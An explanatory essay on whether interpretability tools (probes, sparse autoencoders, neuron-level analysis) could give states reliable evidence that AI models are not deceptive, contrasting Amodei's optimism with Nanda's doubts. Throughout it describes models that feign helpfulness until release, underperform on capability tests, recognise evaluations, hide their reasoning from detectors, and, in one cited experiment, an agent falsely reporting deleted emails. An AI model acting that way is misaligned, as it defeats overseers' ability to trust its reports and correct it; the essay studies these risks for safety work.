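# Forecasts of when interpretability could give evidence about AI models that states could rely on

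## What interpretability is and what the forecasts are about

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, rather than of its outputs. The models studied are mainly large language models, which generate text piece by piece and increasingly operate other software for users. Researchers try to work out which internal processes lead a model to a particular answer. Some do this out of scientific curiosity, and many do it for safety, because examining a model's internals might reveal that it is misleading users even when its answers seem normal.

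Researchers disagree about how dependable these methods will become, and how soon. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set his company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, titled a post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. The answer matters to governments because states that agreed to limit dangerous AI would need some way to check each other's models.

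### Why a trained model is opaque

Programmers write the instructions that make up ordinary software. The developers of a language model instead write a training procedure, which adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers, called weights, until the model produces the right outputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design this process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms that result. The people who run the model can see every simulated neuron, connection and response, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

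People can't safely guess a model's mechanism from its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a small model that learned a form of addition using Fourier transforms, a technique from the mathematics of waves. Researchers worked out the addition method only after the model had learned it.

While a model processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. One list may hold thousands of numbers, and we can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a concept, such as a cat or the French language. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in this space. If feature *i* has direction *W<sub>i</sub>* and is present with strength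 *x<sub>i</sub>*, the activations are the sum *x*<sub>1</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>2</sub> + … over all the features present. Much evidence supports this account for some concepts, but researchers have shown that in some models it does not hold for every concept.

Most neurons in a model carry more than one feature, which makes the model hard to read. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names, depending on context. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

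Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network small enough to understand completely. They gave it five features to store in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

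This arrangement makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours. The network can tolerate or filter out this noise as long as few features occur together, and most concepts are rare in language. Large models also have far more room than this toy example. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), far fewer features are active at any moment than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features.

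### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. They collect activations from examples labeled as having or lacking the property, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons, whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) over many texts about cats. These averages serve as the cat direction. A new text's score is the sum of its three activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the cat direction. The table shows this calculation for four invented texts.

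| Text | Activations | Score | Flagged above 0.5? | Flagged above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A story about a cat | (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.825 | yes | yes |
| A passing mention of a cat | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.54 | yes | no |
| A description of a chair | (0.7, 0.8, 0) | 0.56 | yes | no |
| A recipe for bread | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.15 | no | no |

The chair scores high because it shares a neuron with cats. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe catches both cats but wrongly flags the chair. At 0.6, it no longer flags the chair but misses a cat. No threshold classifies all four correctly. A probe for deception works the same way and has the same trade-off between false alarms and misses, and someone must also first supply examples of deception with trustworthy labels. Sharkey and colleagues add that a probe finds only the concept its makers had in mind, and that a direction that correlates with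 a concept may not be one the model uses.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels. It converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers try to name by looking at the texts that make it nonzero.

The rebuilt activations are imperfect and can lose much of what the model was doing. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced real activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries. The model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The names researchers give to features can also mislead. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Newer tools work differently, such as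 Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a text description and then back into activations.

### Why test results leave a doubt

Probes and sparse autoencoders are white-box methods, which read a model's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, including the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also distinguish grey-box access, where an auditor sees only some of the internals. They object to relying on black-box tests alone because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so testers can easily miss a fault that appears only after an unusual trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

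Deception makes this worse. A deceptive model knowingly misleads its developers or users about its aims or actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes how such a model, if it could recognise a test, might act helpfully until its release or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A deceptive model that recognises a test of honesty passes it, as an honest model does, so a pass is informative only to the extent that honest models pass more often than deceptive ones. As deceptive models get better at recognising tests, that difference shrinks, and running more tests of the same sort does not restore it.

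AI models can already recognize some tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic used a probe to look for it in its model Claude Mythos Preview during safety tests and, according to Astral Codex Ten, found signs of it between 8% and 17% of the time. Recognizing a test is far from scheming, but it shows why testers would like evidence beyond how a model behaves in tests.

Many faults can be found without evidence from a model's internals. Smith and colleagues give the example of flattery, which shows in a chatbot's answers, so developers can measure it and train the model to do it less. Strategic deception differs because the model might work against the measurement. This is the reason for examining a model's internals, and it assumes that they are harder to disguise than answers. That is plausible but has limits. Astral Codex Ten notes that when developers penalise a model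 during training for using a direction that a probe monitors, training can shift the concept to another direction, which the probe doesn't detect.

### Help, detection and certification

People who say interpretability will or will not "work" may be making any of three claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

The weakest claim is that interpretability helps investigators. Anthropic's interpretability team describes its aim roughly as finding problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. A tool can fail often and still be useful for this, provided that, say, one lead in ten is good and investigators can confirm it by other means. Hardly anyone in the debate denies this. Nanda himself calls interpretability a valuable tool that deserves continued investment, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a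 careers organisation, he described himself as a convert to probes, a "really boring technique" that works.

A stronger claim is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", which is how VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes Amodei's goal. This is a claim about a proportion, so to check it, someone has to say which problems count, how many exist, and how many the method found. Striking discoveries in individual models do not establish it, because they leave out the problems the method missed. The wording also doesn't specify what share counts as "most" or how many sound models a method may wrongly flag.

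The most demanding claim is that interpretability can certify that a problem is absent, because the method has to justify a statement about everything in the model. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could begin to argue that none of them takes part in deliberate deception. Superposition makes this hard, since no one knows how many features there are or whether a given list is complete. Even if a method finds 95% of the kinds of problem that people thought to test for, that is little evidence that it would find a kind nobody thought of.

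Nanda mainly doubts that current lines of research will yield high-reliability methods for judging superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than people), whether through interpretability or anything else. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he no longer thinks interpretability can guarantee that a system is not deceptive, and he does not think anything else can. Someone could accept this and still believe Anthropic will meet its goal for the models of 2027. The two forecasts conflict less than their titles suggest, but they differ on how much to rely on a test that finds no problems.

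### Error rates and assurance-grade evidence

A method's detection rate is the share of real problems that it finds, and its miss rate is the share that it fails to find. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound models, or harmless actions, that it flags. The chance that a flagged model is really at fault depends on the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and how common the fault is. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 are deceptive, and that a method has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It would flag 9 deceptive models and about 20 sound ones, so most of the models it flags would be sound.

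A recent experiment shows how strongly the rates depend on the threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday computer tasks under pressure and checked their reports against what they had done. One agent exhausted its search quota, deleted no emails and reported deleting all the ones the user wanted gone. The researchers trained a probe to recognise false reports and tested it on 37 runs with a false report and 295 without. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe caught all 37. At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 1% it caught 7 (18.9%). The probe scored 0.979 on a common summary measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

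Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a second model and read that model's internals, not those of the agents that made the false reports. They took their labels from an AI judge. They also counted false alarms per turn, and runs on the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently on each turn, a 2% rate would flag roughly a quarter of honest runs of that length at least once.

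A developer might find such a probe useful as a first filter. A government deciding whether to trust a rival would want assurance-grade evidence, meaning evidence with known error rates that are low enough for a sceptical outsider to base a high-stakes decision on it. Outsiders must be able to confirm those rates without relying on the developer's word.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. The lowest is an audit of a few weeks in which the auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At the level called "high assurance", auditors have white-box access to all models and carry out interpretability research on them for years. Even then, according to the paper, a party that believed the company would exploit any chance to cheat would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high.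 For such cases the paper proposes a top level with "treaty-grade" confirmation. It judged this level infeasible in January 2026 but possibly ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Much of what the top level adds, such as tamper-evident records, checks on the computing hardware and unannounced inspections, has little to do with interpretability. These measures guard against a deceptive company, but a deceptive model is a further problem because it could fool both an honest company and its auditors.

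A government that holds back a powerful model under an agreement with a rival may want to know that the rival is holding back too. It may also want to know whether the models the rival does run are under their developers' control, since an accident abroad could do damage at home. The developers' assurances, even if sincere, are worth little if the developers have been fooled. Brundage and colleagues name cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety standards as a possible use for their top level, and they base its strictness on arms control.

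It may be hard to convince states with evidence from inside a model. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubted that anyone could convince other people that a model is deceptive without pointing to something it did. A probe score is persuasive only to people who already trust the probe and the examples used to train it, and who accept that the model tested is the one in use.

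## The case that interpretability will become reliable in time

In April 2025, Amodei argued that researchers have a real chance of learning to interpret AI models before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that this goal had often felt very distant, but that several recent results had changed his mind. Since then, one of the field's main techniques has produced disappointing results, and new work on individual neurons has given optimists a different argument.

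### A medical scan for AI models

Amodei compares the tool he wants to an MRI scanner. Developers would scan a finished model, with a high probability of finding many kinds of fault, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick the model into breaking its rules. They would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor uses a second scan to see whether a drug is working. He thinks Anthropic will probably make such tests a key part of how it releases its most capable models.

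He wants to look inside models because asking a model about its intentions is a poor test. He compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be of some use, but nobody would rely on them. He also hopes that internal evidence will settle the argument over how dangerous models are. As he saw it in 2025, nobody had caught a model in deceitful thought outside somewhat artificial experiments, so people had to judge the danger from theory, which some found compelling and others laughable.

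The medical comparison is misleading in one respect, because retraining a model can move a fault somewhere the scan doesn't cover, as it can with probes, while a tumour doesn't adapt to the scanner. A clean scan after retraining would therefore be weaker evidence than a clean first scan, unless the developers also had a separate scan that they hadn't used in the retraining.

### From neurons to features to circuits

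Amodei bases his confidence on a series of advances. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image models found single neurons that responded to recognisable things, such as cars or wheels. They also worked out how some of these neurons were connected. A car neuron, for instance, combined signals from wheel neurons active below the car with other visual signals.

Language models proved harder to interpret because of superposition. But Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and they used an AI system to help label them. One feature represented hedging or hesitating, and another represented genres of music that express discontent.

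The researchers could also turn a feature up or down. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a label because it shows that changing the feature changes what the model does.

Researchers next looked at circuits, which are groups of features that carry out the steps of a computation. Amodei's example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates the feature for Texas through a circuit that handles location, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate the one for Austin. Someone who could follow such steps for any answer could check whether the model's explanation of how it reached that answer was accurate.

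Amodei acknowledged that this work covered only a small part of a model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million found would be about 3% of them. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. He also accepted that even a complete list of features and circuits would not directly make it clear how to make a model safer. As practical evidence, he cited an auditing game in which several teams found a flaw that another team had planted, some with the help of interpretability tools.

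### A goal for 2027 and a bet on the 2030s

In the essay, Amodei gives the company's goal for 2027, which is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He also makes his own forecast. If the field stays on its current course, he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years it will have a true MRI for AI, able to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems. Five years from the essay is April 2030, and ten years is April 2035.

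A company can adopt a goal that it has only a modest chance of meeting, so the 2027 date is not a prediction. The goal also seems less demanding than the bet, because Anthropic could meet it with a tool that works on the models of 2027 but not on far more advanced ones. Even if Anthropic misses the goal, Amodei could still win his bet some years later.

It would be hard to judge whether Anthropic had met the goal, because each of its main terms can be read loosely or strictly.

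| Wording | Easier reading | Harder reading |
|---|---|---|
| "reliably" | Anthropic's own staff usually succeed on Anthropic's models | Outsiders also succeed, on models new to them, with few false alarms |
| "most" | More than half of all problems | Nearly all problems, including rare and serious ones |
| "problems" | Any fault, including weak spots in a model's abilities | Deception and power-seeking in particular |
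| "by 2027" | Before the end of 2027 | Before the start of 2027 |

Suppose a model has 20 faults, of which 18 are ordinary and 2 involve deception. A tool that finds 15 of the ordinary faults and neither case of deception has a detection rate of 75%. That meets the easier reading of "most", and a developer would be glad to have the tool, but a government worried about deceptive models would learn nothing about the two deceptive faults. The date also matters, because in December 2026 the harder deadline is only weeks away and the easier one is a year later.

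Amodei feared that 5 to 10 years would be too slow. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he found it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He therefore described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. If such systems arrive in 2026 or 2027 and the scan arrives between 2030 and 2035, the scan will be three to nine years late. He added that the race was not all-or-nothing, since each advance lets researchers diagnose somewhat more.

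To improve the odds, he suggested that more scientists join the field, especially neuroscientists, who would find it much easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains. He also suggested that governments make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He opposed making the scans compulsory, at least at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

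His other proposal is to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He believes well-enforced controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could "spend" on getting interpretability ready. Without the controls, he expects both sides to reach powerful AI together, and he thinks rivalry would then make any slowdown essentially impossible. That lead would not cover a delay of three to nine years, so his plan also needs interpretability to speed up or powerful AI to come later than he feared. An agreement between the rivals might allow more time, but they would have to check compliance without the scan.

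### The trouble with feature maps, and Gao's reply

The technique behind those 30 million features now looks less promising. According to Astral Codex Ten's history of the field, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models. Different teams that mapped the features of the same model reported different results. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

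This weakens Amodei's case but doesn't refute it. The circuits he describes are groups of features, so an error in identifying the features can carry over into the account of a circuit. And if two teams can map the same model differently, an inspector has no obvious reason to prefer either map. Many researchers responded by choosing more modest aims and using whichever technique worked for the task.

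Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* against giving up the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. He points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes. His own team has worked on circuit sparsity, which aims for circuits with few parts.

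One of his reasons is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on, as in debugging. A programmer who sees only a program's wrong output can guess at a cause and try a fix, but may learn much more by following the program step by step. Similarly, if an honest model and a deceptive one both pass a test of honesty, the mechanisms behind their identical answers should differ.

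A probe might find that difference as well, and much sooner. But full understanding doesn't depend on someone having guessed what to look for, which is a strong reason for a state to want it if it must worry about faults nobody has thought of. That isn't evidence that researchers can achieve it, and some of the field's leading figures have had doubts. Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and started much of this research, has suggested that a large part of what happens in a neural network may be the equivalent of unobservable dark matter.

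### Cammarata's case that most neurons have one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence for such pessimism. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, had helped make the case he now rejects by writing, with Olah and others, the 2020 paper that introduced many researchers to neurons with several unrelated meanings. He calls his essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

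The dispute is about why a neuron responds to several things. If superposition is the reason, the concepts that share a neuron are unrelated, and a researcher who knows one can infer almost nothing about the others. Cammarata proposes that a neuron starts by responding to one thing, then to things related to it, then to things related to those, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last seem unrelated unless one knows that "diy" connects them.

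Cammarata's most careful evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model in which early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He retrained it with architectural improvements that engineers had later developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons in the new version are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the same should have been true of a retrained model of the same size.

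He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that the smaller ones should mix more unrelated concepts, as the toy network of Elhage and colleagues did. Cammarata found instead that neurons in small models cover broader concepts. For example, a single neuron may respond to many kinds of car, while a larger model has separate neurons for particular kinds. The toy network still shows that superposition can occur, but Cammarata's experiments count against it as the main explanation for the neurons of one real image model.

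He also looked again at the field's best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and now thinks it detects a V shape. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, lists other things that activate the neuron, such as foxes' faces and pool tables, and some that don't, such as a snail's shell. According to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, on HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

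For language models, he relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large model with publicly available weights. Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and he treats each sign, or pole, separately. He and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and that about 7% have two related functions. They don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. They report similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers).

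Cammarata warns readers not to rely too heavily on the 90% figure. It depends on what counts as one job and on whether a neuron's weak responses are included. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Mistakes in the tools can push the figure the other way. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", and the tool missed the connection because it checked only the preceding text.

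### How much of the improvement is real

The new estimate of 90% is far higher than the old ones, but the figures aren't directly comparable. In 2023, Cammarata's automated project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers who studied a small model that year gave its median neuron 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, which researchers examined with different tools and scored by different standards. The 1.7% figure also counts whole neurons, while the 90% figure counts poles.

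It is fairer to compare results from the same model. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of those neurons. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the change. The model hasn't changed, so the difference must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

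Nanda thinks the standard is too loose. According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* in IBTimes UK, he thinks several of the essay's examples still seem to have more than one meaning, and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". By contrast, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon treated the essay as historic.

The cat and car neuron shows why the standard matters. "V shape" may well be the best description of what the neuron does, but no one can tell from this neuron alone whether the model has seen a cat. A person or AI tool that searches hard enough may also find something in common among almost any set of examples. A description deserves more trust if it can predict how a neuron will respond to text that wasn't used to write it.

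Cammarata's colleagues ran tests of this kind in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A second model, given only a description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back responses simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads).

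These results make it unlikely that the descriptions are mere stories, but they have limits. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it is unrelated to the neuron's subject. Text on closely related subjects would be a harder test. The simulation failed to recover about a quarter of the damage even for strong activations, which suit the method best. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. They also studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results support Cammarata's general picture but don't confirm his 90% figure.

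Researchers outside Goodfire have found something similar. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looks at what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two questions with little in common, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper. An earlier automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

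Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different moments, but its contribution at any given moment would usually have one meaning. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret a model while it runs.

### From readable neurons to reliable detection

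Even if nearly every neuron has a clear meaning, someone still has to combine those meanings into an account of what the model is doing. Tigges and colleagues found that fairly few neurons matter at one time. Their model sends each token through a few groups of neurons, called experts. They kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts selected, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

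In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) checked whether this holds for other models by measuring how many neurons each of 23 models needed, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the four families of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still grew, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

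The post's title overstates its data, because a model can use a great many neurons that each have a clear meaning. The finding does suggest that models take more work to interpret as they grow, which matters if interpretability has to keep pace with their capabilities. Automated researchers might do most of that work, but someone would then have to trust them.

Nanda worries that researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee a complete picture. Better descriptions of single neurons would not solve this, because neurons can also act in combination. The Hindustan Times explains the problem with a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Among 1,000 active neurons there are 499,500 possible pairs, and far more groups of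 three or four, so nobody can check every combination.

The 2% to 4% of poles that nobody understands are also a problem. In a model with a million neurons, and therefore two million poles, they would number between 40,000 and 80,000. A team can ignore them when it is looking for clues, but not when it wants to certify the absence of deception.

Cammarata answers by comparing a network to a jigsaw puzzle, though he labels part of his argument highly speculative. Each piece placed limits where the others can go, so understanding a whole network might be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. He also doubts that "deception" is a single thing inside a model. It may consist of smaller mechanisms that researchers will recognise only after they have mapped the parts of the network around them. If so, a probe trained to find deception as a whole could detect the wrong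 thing.

If Cammarata is right, Amodei's bet on the early 2030s becomes easier to believe, because researchers could skip the difficult step of untangling a network before they study it. The gain for the 2027 goal is less clear, because nobody can convert the share of readable neurons into a detection rate for model problems. A model with 99% readable neurons could still have a dangerous plan spread across many of them. The policy writer Dean Ball is hopeful about the discovery and imagines a near-perfect "brain scan" that runs while a model is in use, but he cautions in *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about his findings and wrong about what they mean. Several of the optimists also have a commercial interest in interpretability. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic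 would try to turn interpretability into a business advantage.

The most direct evidence on safety is mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their important advantage over those classifiers is that they don't need labels. That could justify some loss of accuracy in detecting deception, where trustworthy labels are scarce, although harmful text is much easier to detect than a model that hides its aims.

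Shone and Dunlap had more success when they compared a model's neurons before and after further training. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the model. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how they hid it. An inspector could use such a comparison to check a developer's claim that a model had lost a dangerous ability, provided the developer handed over the weights of both versions.

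## The case that it will not reliably catch deceptive models

Nanda published his post on 4 May 2025, soon after Amodei's essay appeared. He runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which works on the branch of interpretability that tries to explain how a model computes its answers. He had also done a lot to popularise that branch, so his doubts come from someone who knows the tools well and had reasons to defend them.

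### How Nanda changed his mind

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. He once listed 20 ways it might help make AI safe. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputed most of them. The post argued that other methods would probably be better for anything people wanted from interpretability, especially dealing with deceptive models.

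Rob Wiblin, who later interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI models are thinking. Nanda still sees value in the research, but he now expects a good chance of a moderate benefit instead of a small chance of an enormous one, and his team has changed its strategy to match. Other critics are harsher. Christopher Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field are used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal, despite fast technical progress and a growing number of successes.

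Nanda wrote the post to refute the claim, which he had attributed to Amodei, that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. On rereading Amodei's essay, he found that it doesn't explicitly go that far, so he apologised and changed the framing. He stood by his argument, which also applies to the weaker claim that interpretability is one realistic route to high reliability.

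### Why thoughts seem harder to fake than words

Nanda rejects the usual argument for examining a model's internals. According to that argument, a deceptive model can give the same answers as an honest one, but it presumably has to compute something the honest model doesn't, such as which answer will satisfy the testers while leaving its real aim intact. Faking these computations seems much harder than faking an answer.

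Nanda finds the argument for relying on interpretability instead of black-box tests simple and compelling, but he calls it an "isolated demand for rigor" because its supporters reject black-box tests for being unable to rule out deception without asking whether interpretability can. He thinks interpretability has equally deep problems, even when a model isn't trying to hide its thoughts.

He also thinks clever black-box tests could achieve more than people expect. Testers might edit a model's chain of thought so that it already contains the conclusion that nobody is testing the model. They might put the same question to many copies that can't coordinate their answers, and look for inconsistencies. Or they might set up a honeypot, a situation that tempts a deceptive model to reveal its intentions.

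Commenters on the post raised two objections to treating the methods alike. One was that black-box tests can't distinguish two models that give the same answers in every test, even in principle, while examining their internals might. This is true, and the internals matter because testers can try only some of the possible inputs. If two models behaved safely on every possible input, both would be safe.

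Another reader noted that AI companies work hard to make a model's words sound friendly. Researchers' small test models have had much less of this training, so black-box methods that work on them may fail on commercial products. Internal signals could be more trustworthy because developers have put less effort into shaping them, but interpretability would lose this advantage if developers began to train models to look good when examined with interpretability tools.

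The value of black-box methods may also change. Nanda expects the chain of thought to remain informative on the hardest tasks, since a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps. Another researcher replied that the models most in need of monitoring might well reason in "neuralese", streams of internal numbers that people can't read. If so, black-box testers would lose one of their best sources of evidence, and interpretability would matter more but be no more reliable than before.

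### Errors, missing answers and hidden thoughts

Nanda's first worry is that the tools miss things because of superposition and the errors sparse autoencoders make. Researchers may also misread the features they find, or explain only a fraction of the model's behaviour.

Tools can also raise false alarms. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post about newer tools that describe activations in words, warns that a description might mention reasoning about being tested when the activations contain no such reasoning. A developer who trusted such a tool might spend weeks investigating a sound model.

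It is hard to know how often such errors occur because there is no independent record of what a model is really thinking. A doctor can check a scan against what a surgeon finds, whereas interpretability researchers mostly have to use indirect measures, such as how accurately a probe classifies examples.

Such measures can mislead badly. In one experiment, researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a probe on the activations. The probe could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, because even random calculations preserve traces of the words in a sentence, and the probe can learn to use those traces. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model itself has any concept of a good or bad review. Comparing a trained model with a random one would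 expose this mistake, but not every similar one.

Models also seem to have a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned behaviours alongside their interpretable parts. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the interpretable parts, but he can't be sure. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, those parts are larger than Nanda assumed in 2025, though a rare behaviour could still depend on the long tail.

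Nanda is less worried about scale. In 2025, most of the field's best results came from toy models or from language models that were already out of date. He thought this problem could be solved, though doing so would probably take a lot of work by AI systems, which would introduce errors of their own. Cammarata's report on much larger models has since weakened the objection about scale. One reader raised a related concern that if a model keeps learning while in use, any account of its internals could soon be out of date. Another participant answered that moderate learning probably wouldn't break the tools, and that developers could afford to rebuild them from time to time.

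Finally, a model might hide its thoughts. Nanda suggests that a smart AI could learn to organise its computations so that the tools can't read them, though he accepts that this may be harder than faking answers. Developers could also cause this by accident. In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one participant says they could do so by training a model directly against a detector, or by trying several training methods and keeping the one whose model scores best on the detector. The participant prefers the second approach, but accepts that it too would make detection less likely to work, perhaps much less.

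Suppose a detector misses 10% of deceptive models, and a developer tries ten training methods that each happen to produce a deceptive model. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten models passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The developer would then release a deceptive model that had passed a test with a 90% detection rate, even though no model had tried to evade the test.

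### The problem of proving a negative

Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is deceptive than to show that it isn't. If researchers find signs of a deceptive plan, they can check them by other means, for example by looking for an input that makes the model act on the plan. If they find no signs, the model may have no such plan, or they may have missed the signs.

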